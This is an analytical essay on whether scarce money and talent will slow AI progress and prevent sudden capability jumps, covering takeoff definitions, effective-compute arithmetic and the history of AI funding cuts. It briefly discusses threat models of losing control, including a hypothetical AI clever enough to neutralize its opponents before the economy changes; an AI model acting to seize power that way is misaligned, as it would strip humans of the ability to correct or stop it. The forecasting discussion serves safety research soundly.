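# Do Limits on Funding and Talent Slow AI Enough to Prevent Sudden Jumps in Capability?

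## What is the claim that scarce money and talent will slow AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that people need thought to do, such as writing, programming or proving theorems. Building the strongest systems requires expensive compute, which is the calculation that goes into training and running a system, or the hardware that supplies it. It also requires researchers and engineers, who are expensive because few of them know how to train such systems well. Many in the field expect AI to eventually match and then surpass people at nearly all mental work, and some fear that people could lose control of it. The danger depends partly on speed, because society would have a better chance of learning to test, correct and govern such machines over decades than over weeks.

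One appealing economic argument is that AI will come slowly because money and skilled people are scarce, and that companies and governments will learn to manage it along the way. This argument combines two claims, that AI will be delayed and that it will develop gradually, and either could be true without the other.

### The argument in premises

In full, the argument runs:

1. Advanced AI needs a great deal of money and many skilled people.
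2. The supply of both grows slowly.
3. So the capability of AI systems rises gradually, without sudden jumps.
4. So control methods have time to mature. These include alignment research (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), testing, oversight, security and law.

Writers make parts of this claim more often than the whole. In an early, related argument from economics, Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, tied explosive growth to the supply of investment capital. He argued that technology determines how much capital the economy can use, but human nature determines how much people will supply, since they would rather have things now than later. He thought a new technology could push the world into a much faster mode of growth only if it greatly raised the return on investment. Some years later, the futurist Anders Sandberg put "investment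 availability" second on a list of seven things that might limit how fast intelligence can amplify itself. Loosemore (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, set out to refute the list.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, recently argued that spending on AI has grown very fast and must soon stop doing so. *What happens if we have another AI winter* quotes a debate in which he put the cost of the biggest training run of 2020 (the long computation that produces a model) at three to five million dollars, and said that spending had since grown by two and a half orders of magnitude, or about 300-fold. Another increase of that size would mean a $500 billion run in 2030, and "there's just not enough money in the world" for that. He therefore expects progress to taper off, with at least a mild AI winter (a period of reduced funding and interest), unless AI has already begun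 to automate the economy by then. That condition is important, and a 300-fold rise in five years is also hard to reconcile with the word "slowly" in the second premise.

*The case for AGI by 2030* extends the point to talent. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI about as able as a person at all kinds of tasks.) Investment in compute and in research on better methods "cannot continue increasing at current rates much beyond 2030", so either AI begins to speed up its own progress before then or progress probably slows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a more cautious version of the claim. Leading training runs cost about $500 million in compute, the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion, and if revenue doesn't follow, companies may cut spending sharply. The report describes the result as "a potential ceiling on capability progress", with further gains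 depending more on better algorithms.

The support for the last step, that slower progress would be safer, is mostly hopeful remarks. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* says that if the current boom in language models proves to be a bubble, "there will be more time to prepare for AGI". *What happens if we have another AI winter* reports that its author has heard people express the same hope but doubts that they would use the time well.

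This claim is easy to confuse with two others. In a summary of the gradualist position, *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* describes a "continuous ramping up of investment in and capabilities of AI". Gradualists of this kind expect smooth progress as investment grows, so their view does not depend on money being scarce. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, one side of a debate holds that the external world limits progress, whatever the budget. Evidence for either view is not necessarily evidence that a shortage of funds makes AI progress gradual.

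### Takeoff and sudden jumps

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classed takeoffs by their length. *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter summary for a reading group on the book, gives his categories: slow takeoffs last decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes to days. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* explains that he thought a slow takeoff reasonably safe because humanity would have time to coordinate and to solve the alignment problem. That reasoning applies only if takeoff lasts decades or longer.

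Other writers use different starting points. In a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measures the time from when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could do all of them. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he gives about a 50% chance that this takes less than three years and about a 25% chance that it takes less than one, assuming AGI arrives by 2100.

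A sudden jump, or discontinuity, is an advance equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate, made at once or nearly so. The research group AI Impacts measures jumps in years. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a performance measure that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, until a new development now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken a century at the old rate but took five years, so the jump is worth 95 years. Smaller jumps also count. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* uses the example of a leap in computer chess in 2007 worth a bit over five years.

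A takeoff can be fast without containing any jump. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares such a takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher than the one next to it but the slope is still too steep to ski safely. So even if scarce money ruled out jumps, premise four would not follow, because progress might still be continuous and very fast.

In 2018, alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. At about 3% growth a year, output takes more than twenty years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, so a slow takeoff would give the world a few years of very unusual growth as a warning before output doubled in a single year. Kokotajlo checked the same four-to-one ratio against estimates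 of past world output. He found only two apparent cases in which output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. One was between 4000 and 3000 BC. The other was between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, and is less certain because the records are thin.

A takeoff can pass this test and still be worryingly fast. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers a case where AI can replace people at any work, world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, raising the total from twice human output to four times. Four years before AI matched human output, it was producing about 1% as much as people. With a little growth in human output, the total also doubled over those four years, so the takeoff counts as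 slow. It would count as moderate on Bostrom's scale, and his argument for safety does not cover it.

Kokotajlo objects to using economic output as a yardstick at all. He argues that people should care about the point of no return, when they lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. More capable AI would cause both that loss and faster economic growth, but each would follow after its own lag, and there is no particular reason for the lags to match. For example, by 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, while world output was still roughly on its old trend. He also imagines an AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. It is too expensive to transform the economy but clever enough to neutralize its opponents, and a four-year doubling of output comes only after the contest is over.

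Christiano was not persuaded, because he expects AI products to have far shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, which would let them speed up the economy in the months or years before much stronger versions exist. But Kokotajlo seems to be right about which quantity matters for an argument about time to prepare, even if it is much harder to measure than output.

### How money becomes capability

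Bostrom's model of takeoff is a ratio:

rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of improvement

Bostrom calls the effort "optimization power" and the difficulty "recalcitrance". Money and talent mainly affect the effort, because companies turn money into researchers' hours and chips for their experiments. The difficulty depends on the method. Bostrom thinks it may be low for hardware, since a project can grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* points out that he offered his equations as "intended for illustration only". Nobody has a unit for measuring intelligence on such a scale. Still, the ratio of effort to difficulty is useful for finding the gap in the scarcity argument.

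Scarce money and talent limit only effort, the top of the fraction. If effort grows by a fifth in a year and the difficulty stays the same, the rate of improvement grows by a fifth. But if a single missing idea turns up when everything else is ready and cuts the difficulty to a tenth, improvement goes ten times as fast on the same budget. Bostrom considers this possible for AI algorithms. One participant in the reading group objected that this seldom happens on a large scale in any field. The objection is fair, but it concerns how discoveries work and has nothing to do with funding.

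The effort may not stay scarce either. Bostrom expects human-level AI to attract interest and investment. Loosemore goes further and predicts that governments would spare no effort to reach it before their rivals, as with the Apollo programme, and that the investment climate "would quickly become irrelevant". He offers no data for this, but his prediction shows that the claim depends on scarcity lasting into takeoff. Money can be short until AI reaches human level and plentiful during takeoff, and by then AI that does AI research might supply much of the effort.

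For the systems of today there is a more practical piece of bookkeeping. Davidson works with "effective compute", which combines the amount of compute with the quality of the algorithms that run on it. Split the compute into what a developer spends and what each dollar buys, and growth in effective compute comes from three factors:

effective compute = spending × price-performance × algorithmic efficiency

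Price-performance is how much calculation one dollar of hardware buys. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields, and most of the talent goes into improving it. In an illustrative year, a developer spends 2.5 times as much as the year before, a dollar buys 1.4 times as much calculation, and better methods make each calculation three times as effective. Effective compute then grows 2.5 × 1.4 × 3 = 10.5 times. If the developer freezes its budget and the other two factors keep improving at the same rate, effective compute still grows 1.4 × 3 = 4.2 times a year, and growth that used to take twelve months takes about twenty.

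Scarce money may slow AI by more than the direct loss of compute suggests, because researchers also need compute to find better methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this dependence. It measures capability by time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that an AI system can complete at a given reliability. In the model, the growth of time horizons must be proportional to the growth of compute. Under OpenAI's own projection of its compute, AI that completes month-long tasks with 80% reliability arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. This is about the best support for the claim that scarcity will delay AI. But the model assumes there is no runaway in which AI improves its own software without more hardware, so it cannot be used to estimate how steep such a rise would be.

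Smooth growth in effective compute also does not guarantee smooth growth in what AI can do. A system may gain little from one tenfold increase in effective compute and a great deal from the next. The third premise holds only if capability rises steadily with effective compute, and scarce money and talent do not ensure that it does.

### Date and steepness

People in the field separate timelines from takeoff speed. According to CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, timelines "tell us when transformative AI might arrive". Takeoff speed is how quickly capability and impact grow once it does. Grace (2022) notes in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that a fall in general funding is one way AI progress could slow, but a slowdown can delay transformative AI without making takeoff slower.

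Suppose human-level AI would arrive in 2032 and AI would then take eighteen months to far surpass human ability. If investors paused funding for three years and then resumed exactly where they stopped, human-level AI would arrive in 2035, but going from there to far beyond human ability would still take eighteen months. Everyone would gain three years to prepare, which may be very valuable, but no extra time to react once AI reached human level.

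*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) presents a model that allows a less artificial comparison. In the model, the pace of progress equals research productivity times the square root of research compute, so quadrupling compute only doubles the pace. Compute doubles every six months, and productivity rises tenfold as the AI improves from an automated programmer to one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. The AI takes about 15 months to cover the first half of that range and about 3 months to cover the second.

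If developers have half as much compute at every date, and a constant share of it goes to research, the same equations give about 22 months for the whole climb instead of 18. The second half still takes only a little over 3 months, because developers reach it later, when their compute has had longer to grow. If compute stops growing at the start, the whole climb takes about 31 months and the second half takes between 7 and 8. So in this model, scarcity can flatten the rise only if it is severe and lasts throughout the climb. A smaller budget that grows at the same rate mostly delays the rise. These results depend on the numbers chosen for the model, especially the tenfold gain in productivity, and those numbers are guesses about systems that do not yet exist.

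The opposing view is that scarcity may delay a jump and make it larger, because chips, methods and money can accumulate unused (an overhang) until some developer applies them all at once. Grace lists a version of this argument among the reasons people give against slowing AI down. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon than if it comes late.

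## Did past funding cuts slow AI research?

Governments and companies have cut their support for AI research several times since the 1960s. These cuts are only weak evidence that scarce money delays AI, because sponsors mostly cut a line of research after it had disappointed them, and research that has run into trouble tends to slow down whatever its budget.

### Machine translation, 1966

The first big funding cut was to machine translation. From the mid-1950s, the US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) paid researchers to write programs that would translate foreign texts, mainly Russian scientific papers, into English. In 1964, at the agencies' request, the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. ALPAC's *Language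 and Machines* (1966) put federal spending at about $20 million over ten years: $11.9 million from the Department of Defense, $6.6 million from the NSF and $1.3 million from the CIA. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, estimates that American research on translation received closer to $12 million or $13 million, because the larger figure includes computer equipment, some linguistics with little bearing on translation, and the committee's own $59,000 cost.

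The committee found no shortage of human translators. About 500 were registered with the employment service in Washington and looking for work. The Air Force's machine system cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, including human correction of its output, while outside contractors charged $33. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial American funding of machine translation for some twenty years. But in a statement printed with the report, Pierce proposed spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on the computer study of language, more than the agencies had averaged on translation over the previous decade.

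The decline had also begun before the committee reported. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, and Georgetown University, whose system the committee criticized, received nothing after 1963. The Air Force's yearly spending fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, then rose to $2 million in 1964 and fell to $680,000 in 1965. Some work continued after the report, at Wayne State University until 1972, at the University of Texas until 1975, and in Europe and Japan.

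Did the cut delay machine translation? Victor Yngve, who ran the project at MIT, told the committee that the field lacked basic knowledge and that it was "anybody's guess" how soon it would come. In the late 1980s, IBM developed a method that did work, as the historian Thomas Haigh recounts in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM. IBM's researchers had started with speech recognition. Instead of writing grammar rules, they had a computer estimate, from a huge body of text, how likely each word was to follow another. Much of the text came from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while fighting antitrust cases. By 1984 the system could recognize speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence.

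A government grant could not have produced that method in 1967, because little text existed in machine-readable form and even in 1984 the calculation strained the computing resources of a company that made mainframes. The American cut probably deprived the field of trained people and practical experience, but it seems to have delayed translation itself by much less than the twenty-year gap in funding.

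### Lighthill and ARPA

Britain's Science Research Council, the main public funder of university science, asked the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill to assess AI. McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* explains that the council wanted help deciding which funding requests to grant. Lighthill's report, *Artificial Intelligence*, gave a lay person's view of the field after two months of reading and discussion. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) found that the council had steered Lighthill at the outset, although his report appeared independent.

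In his 1973 report, Lighthill accepted that work on factory automation had brought real gains and that computers had helped psychology and neurology, as the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) recounts, but he thought little of "pure" AI research. One of his technical objections was that many AI programs searched through possible steps towards a goal, and the number of possibilities multiplies with every step. If each step offers ten choices, a computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further ahead. Lighthill wrote that in theorem proving this "combinatorial explosion" was rapidly cancelling out the benefit of more computer power. If he was right, a larger budget would have done little to improve those methods.

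Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, then the leading British centre for AI, lost the most. Haigh argues in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM) that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing the laboratory's funding. He doesn't say how much British researchers lost, and he thinks it is unclear whether the report set off a wider international collapse.

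AI research at Edinburgh continued. In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill claimed that the reorganization after his report had helped it to flourish while Michie "moved to the sidelines". Lighthill was defending his own record, so his claim deserves some skepticism. The same year, Roger Needham, who had basically agreed with Lighthill in 1973, and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reviewed British AI research. They evidently thought the work at Edinburgh was worth doing but lacked resources, since they recommended a "significant upgrading" of its staff and facilities.

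AI research in the United States depended heavily on the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). ARPA reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, most of it at MIT and Stanford, and it demanded no specific results. In a law Haigh dates to 1973, Congress barred the agency from funding research without direct relevance to military needs, because it was worried in the Vietnam years about the military's hold over universities. ARPA kept funding AI but attached more conditions, and responsibility for basic research shifted towards the NSF. As with the British cut, Haigh gives no total.

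A researcher could stay in AI after such a cut, as Peter Hart of the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) did. When ARPA's funding for SRI's robot project ended, he turned to software that captured the knowledge of geologists, and he later ran an AI laboratory for the oil-services company Schlumberger.

Of these early cuts, Congress's change of policy provides the most useful evidence, because Congress made it for reasons that had little to do with how well AI research was going. But it is hard to measure.

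### Was there a first AI winter?

On the standard account, these events produced the first AI winter. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, dates it from the mid-1970s to 1980 and treats the Lighthill report as its marker. Haigh argues that no such winter happened. He cites the membership of SIGART, the AI special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what should have been the worst years, it had 3,500.

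That is growth of about 23% a year, compared with about 19% in the four years before the Lighthill report. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Other evidence also suggests that interest in AI was growing. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, and the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books during the decade.

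Haigh concedes that people at a few prominent laboratories may have suffered. He thinks this explains the legend, since most of the people who later gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs came from those laboratories.

Haigh's figures are good evidence that interest in AI grew, but weaker evidence about research. Anyone who joined SIGART presumably wanted its bulletin, but might have had no grant, no time for research and no computer large enough for it. Membership could triple while the money behind each serious project fell. The elite laboratories also trained the field's teachers, so harm to them could matter more than a head count suggests. The AI textbooks that Haigh found from 1971 to 1977 had eight authors, all with degrees from MIT or Stanford.

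The standard account has the opposite weakness, because it generalizes from grants at a handful of institutions to the whole field. Neither grants nor membership measures results. Researchers made substantial progress in the 1970s as they moved from seeking a general method of reasoning to developing ways of encoding knowledge, which led to the commercial boom of the 1980s. Haigh seems to be right that the field as a whole didn't shrink, but he hasn't shown that the cuts did no damage.

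### The boom of the 1980s and its collapse

The boom rested on expert systems, programs that draw conclusions by applying "if this, then that" rules. Engineers write these rules by interviewing specialists, such as doctors or geologists, about what they know. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Haigh's article in Communications of the ACM, describes the most famous commercial example, XCON, which worked out how to configure computers ordered from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). It began with 480 rules, and DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. According to Senator, estimates typically put commercial investment in expert systems at about $1 billion in 1985.

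Governments joined in largely because of Japan, whose Fifth Generation project aimed to build computers that people could address in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who had cofounded three expert-system companies, campaigned for a massive American response. Britain launched the Alvey programme, Europe launched ESPRIT, and the US government sponsored an industrial research consortium called MCC. DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. Galanos's preprint history *To Have Done with The Metaphor of Summers and Winters* describes the initiative as a ten-year, $1 billion programme. DARPA won over Congress by promising military uses, including self-driving vehicles. Its planners assumed that existing methods were ready for large-scale use and needed mainly better hardware.

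By 1984 some researchers expected a crash. At that year's main American AI conference, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which autonomous vehicles fail, the Japanese government gets out of computing, every start-up fails and researchers rename their projects to escape the backlash. He said some people called this the "AI Winter".

At the end of 1987, DARPA abandoned the autonomous land vehicle it was developing under its Strategic Computing Initiative, partly because of disappointing results and partly because of budget cuts under President Reagan. A 1989 plan for continuing the initiative replaced "machine intelligence" with "software", and DARPA later shifted its computing funding towards high-performance numerical work. DARPA's speech recognition research had gone well, however, and the self-driving vehicle research it had funded at Carnegie Mellon University became a foundation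 for later projects.

Companies withdrew because expert systems proved expensive to maintain. The rules needed constant upkeep, and by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems. Haigh notes that few other firms could afford this, "particularly as a shortage of AI specialists had driven up wages". Scarce talent therefore helped end a boom in AI by raising maintenance costs. Firms that built special computers for AI software also lost out to makers of cheaper general-purpose machines.

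Haigh thinks this slump was real, and his evidence is much stronger than any for the 1970s. Combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its 1986 peak, was lowest around 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s. Grants became harder to get, which left fewer openings for graduate students and young researchers. Established professors mostly stayed in their posts, and universities went on teaching AI. The slump may have been largely British and American. In South Korea, funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

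Part of the apparent decline came from work that continued without being called AI. Companies kept using rule-based programs but called them "business logic", and Oracle built rule processing into its databases. IBM had never classed its speech research as AI. Counts of AI conferences or of mentions of AI in books therefore overstate the slump.

### Neural networks in the lean years

Haigh thinks AI became more varied after the crash because researchers had lost faith in the dominant methods and were more willing to try others. In 1988, just as the boom was ending, Judea Pearl published the main account of his method for programs to reason with probabilities instead of certainties. Statistical methods had taken over language processing by about 1992. By the end of the decade, ordinary personal computers could transcribe continuous speech.

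Cyc is a useful comparison because money and persistence weren't enough to make its approach work. The project aimed to write down enough common sense for a program to learn the rest by reading. The MCC consortium funded it generously from the 1980s, and a private company took it over when MCC began to break up in 1994. Cyc has since grown to 30 million rules without fulfilling its founder's vision.

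The most important approach to survive was the neural network, a program made of simple units joined by weights that it adjusts to learn from examples. The US Navy paid for early work on these networks in the late 1950s, but in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with a single layer of weights could recognize only a limited range of patterns. By the early 1980s the leading AI textbooks omitted the subject or dismissed it in a line or two.

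In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper in *Nature* on training networks with several layers. Their method, backpropagation, starts from the error in a network's answer and works backwards through the layers to calculate how to adjust each weight. It needed a lot of computation and many examples.

From the mid-1980s, researchers at Bell Labs trained neural networks to read handwritten digits, using examples from the US Postal Service, which wanted to read ZIP codes automatically. The laboratory also worked on special chips for neural networks. By 1996, commercial cheque-processing machines used its digit reader.

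Even so, neural networks remained marginal until the 2010s. Most of the work continued in small groups outside the old centres of AI, led by Hinton in Toronto, Yann LeCun in New York, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Jürgen Schmidhuber in Lugano. Hinton had begun his doctorate at Edinburgh in 1972, shortly before the Lighthill report appeared, and later left Carnegie Mellon partly because he objected to American computer scientists' involvement in Reagan's missile defence programme. In 2012 he and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a network called AlexNet in ImageNet, an image-recognition contest. AlexNet ran on graphics processors, a cheap source of parallel computing power. It beat every rival by a wide margin, and a rush of investment followed.

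### Would more money have brought deep learning sooner?

Deep learning, the use of networks with many layers, might have arrived earlier if its researchers had had more funding. In 2009 Hinton started a summer project at Microsoft to apply neural networks to speech. According to the journalist Cade Metz, whom Haigh quotes, within months he and two graduate students had matched a system that a very large company had been working on for more than a decade. If three people could do that so quickly, someone with funding could probably have done it a few years earlier. The field had so few people that many useful experiments must have gone undone.

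Hardware costs limit how far this argument goes. At the illustrative rate from the first section, a dollar buys 1.4 times as much calculation each year. If the computing for an experiment cost $1,000 in 2012, the same calculation would have cost about $29,000 in 2002 and about $840,000 in 1992. A decent grant could have covered the 2002 cost, but the 1992 cost would have required something like a national programme, particularly since researchers need many failed runs for each one that works. The true rate may have differed, but at any plausible rate the cost rises steeply for earlier years. The roboticist Hans Moravec blamed slow progress on decades of stagnant computing power in AI laboratories.

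Training examples were also scarce. The ImageNet collection of labelled pictures dates from the late 2000s, and far fewer digital photographs existed in the early 1990s. More money could have paid people to label pictures earlier, but it could hardly have supplied the pictures themselves.

So extra money would plausibly have brought deep learning forward by some years, perhaps by as much as a decade. Twenty years seems much less plausible. This assumes that funders would have given the money to the right people, and in the 1980s they didn't. Galanos notes that the Strategic Computing plan left out neural networks. In 1988 the leader of a separate DARPA study of neural networks wrote that he personally expected them to bring the next major advance in computing. DARPA's planners were right that better hardware would matter a great deal, but they had not planned for neural networks, the method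 that gained most from it.

### Cause, effect and public money

It is hard to say how much any cut slowed AI, because funding and progress fell together and the lack of progress may have caused the cuts. Machine translation lost its funding after ten years of poor results, and expert systems lost theirs when customers found them brittle and expensive. Congress's restriction on ARPA is less affected by this problem, and in the years that followed, the number of people interested in AI grew faster than before. That is mild evidence against the idea that a cut imposed from above stops a field, though nobody knows how fast AI would have advanced if ARPA had kept its old freedom.

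The cuts also provide evidence only about whether less funding delays progress. AI in those decades was nowhere near human level, so no one could observe whether scarce money made progress beyond that level more gradual.

Most of the money was also public. Haigh suggests that AI depended on a few government agencies mainly because for decades it produced little that companies would buy. One critical report or new law could take away much of a laboratory's income. On the commercial side of the 1980s boom, by contrast, start-ups lost their investors as sales slumped, while the professors kept their jobs.

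## How much of AI progress since 2012 did rising spending buy?

Before 2012, booms and winters in AI funding had little visible effect on how much compute researchers used. An addendum to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis also known as "AI and Compute", shows that from 1959 to 2012 the compute used to train well-known learning systems doubled about every two years, roughly in step with better chips. The older figures are accurate only to within a factor of ten, so they might not show a dip lasting some years. From 2012, compute doubled every 3.4 months, growing roughly tenfold a year. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in 2017, took 300,000 times as much compute to train as AlexNet had five years earlier.

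Chips did not improve nearly that fast. OpenAI mostly credited researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. AlexNet ran on two graphics processors. Most large projects used one to eight until 2014. From 2014 to 2016 they used 10 to 100, and adding more brought diminishing returns. New training techniques and faster connections between chips then raised the limit. So money alone could not have bought AlphaGo Zero in 2013, and some of the progress that seems to come from spending also depended on research into how to use more chips.

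### More chips, longer runs and cheaper calculation

*Trends in AI*, a statistics page from the research organization Epoch AI (updated November 2026), lists three sources of growth in training compute: developers run more chips in parallel, train for longer and use better chips. The first two cost money, since training for twice as long on the same chips uses twice as many chip-hours.

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of training 41 models, each among the ten that had used the most compute when it was released. A developer still owns its chips after a training run, so the estimates include only the value the chips lost during the run, plus electricity. The chips and other equipment for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost about $800 million to buy, but the run cost about $40 million on this measure. The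 cost of such runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), or 2.5-fold when calculated from cloud rental prices. The paper assumes that the price-performance of chips was improving about 1.4-fold a year.

These are the spending and hardware figures from the first section's example, and together they imply that training compute grows 3.5-fold a year. The 2.5-fold figure already includes longer training runs. Cottier and colleagues cite growth in training times of about 1.2-fold a year, but later work by Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in leading language models' training compute since 2018 to longer runs, which implies that training times grew faster than that. Runs cannot get longer forever, because a developer that trains for years ends up with a model built on outdated chips and methods. If runs stop getting longer, compute may grow more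 slowly after 2027 unless developers add chips faster.

The latest figures are higher. According to Epoch AI, training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and the cost of training 3.5-fold. Chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, but it barely changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

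Because these factors multiply, counting doublings is the fair way to compare them. Training compute grew fivefold a year, which is 2.3 doublings, while its cost grew 3.5-fold, which is 1.8. Higher spending therefore accounts for a little over three-quarters of the growth in training compute, and cheaper hardware for most of the rest. The older figures give nearly the same split.

### How much did better methods add?

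Researchers have to infer algorithmic efficiency because they can't observe it directly. They measure how much models have improved, subtract the improvement that extra compute explains, and attribute the rest to better methods. If they overestimate the effect of compute, they therefore underestimate the effect of better methods, and vice versa.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) did this with more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of predicting text. The compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval: about 5 to 14 months). That is a gain of just under threefold a year, close to the figure in the example. The paper also found that growth in compute contributed more to the improvement than better methods did.

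A later estimate is about twice as high. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models to measure how far a model rises on the scale when only its compute grows. Models of the same generation differ in size but share their training methods. The results imply that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year on average.

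The two older Llama generations alone give an estimate of four- or fivefold a year, while Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. Extra compute improved the Llama 3.1 models less, so more of the industry's progress is attributed to better methods. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but saw no strong reason to exclude it, and their full range runs from no gain at all to fiftyfold a year. The best models' capability scores rose by about 0.55 units a year. In the central estimate, better methods would have raised them by about 0.3 units a year if compute had stayed constant. Growth in compute therefore accounts for a little under half of the rise, including about a third of the rise that came from higher spending.

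Whitfill and colleagues used a different method, based on the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and estimated 3.5-fold a year, with an interval from about 2 to 37. Threefold is a reasonable figure for an example, but none of this work determines the rate precisely.

### Gains that need scale

Treating spending and methods as separate has a deeper problem. The 2024 estimate implied that better methods made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for this gain by measuring individual improvements. They trained small language models, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to perform as well. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. From other research,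 they estimated that the improvements they hadn't tested contributed less than another factor of ten. At small scale, they could therefore explain a gain of less than 100-fold.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from two changes that help more as compute grows. The first was the move from the LSTM, an older network that reads text one word at a time, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. An LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the larger budgets of 2017 gives about 77 times. The second change was a better rule for dividing a training budget between a bigger network and more text. Carried forward to 2023 budgets, the two changes account for 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, again counting in doublings.

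The largest networks in these experiments had only 29 million adjustable weights, a tiny fraction of a leading model's size, so the figures for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation. It is also unclear how many developers followed the older rule for dividing a budget. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the bias towards large scale as conclusively shown, which seems too strong. But the experiments compared LSTMs and transformers directly, and the gap between them widened from 8 to 29, which is hard to dismiss.

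If these results hold, some of the gain that researchers credit to methods depended on spending. A company with a 2012 budget could have adopted the transformer in 2017 and gained much less from it than Google did.

### What would a spending freeze do?

Effective compute grows 10.5-fold a year in the first section's example. That is 3.4 doublings, of which spending supplies 1.3, or 39%. A thousandfold rise takes

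log 1,000 ÷ log 10.5 = 2.9 years.

If developers freeze their spending at the current yearly amount, growth falls to 4.2-fold a year, and the same rise takes

log 1,000 ÷ log 4.2 = 4.8 years.

The freeze costs 1.9 years. With the newer figures of 3.5 for spending and 1.49 for price-performance, the rise takes 2.5 years without a freeze and 4.6 years with one, so the delay is about the same. The rate of progress in methods matters much more:

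| Yearly gain from methods | Years for a thousandfold rise, spending growing 2.5-fold a year | Years with spending frozen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 20.5 |
| 1.8-fold | 3.8 | 7.5 |
| 3-fold | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| 6-fold | 2.3 | 3.2 |

The 1.8-fold row uses the slow end of the 2024 estimate, and the sixfold row uses the central 2025 estimate. Scarce money would slow AI progress a great deal if methods have stopped improving, but barely at all if they are improving quickly.

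A freeze also makes the rise less steep, by about two-fifths if one counts in doublings, but only while it lasts.

The true delay could be longer than 1.9 years because the calculation is based on methods still improving threefold a year on a frozen budget. Researchers need compute to test new ideas, and some ideas improve results only at a larger scale. In an extreme case that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers, better methods raise capability only until training compute becomes the limit, and developers then have to wait for more compute. In a milder case, the freeze might cut the yearly gain from methods from threefold to 1.8-fold. The thousandfold rise would then take 7.5 years instead of 4.8.

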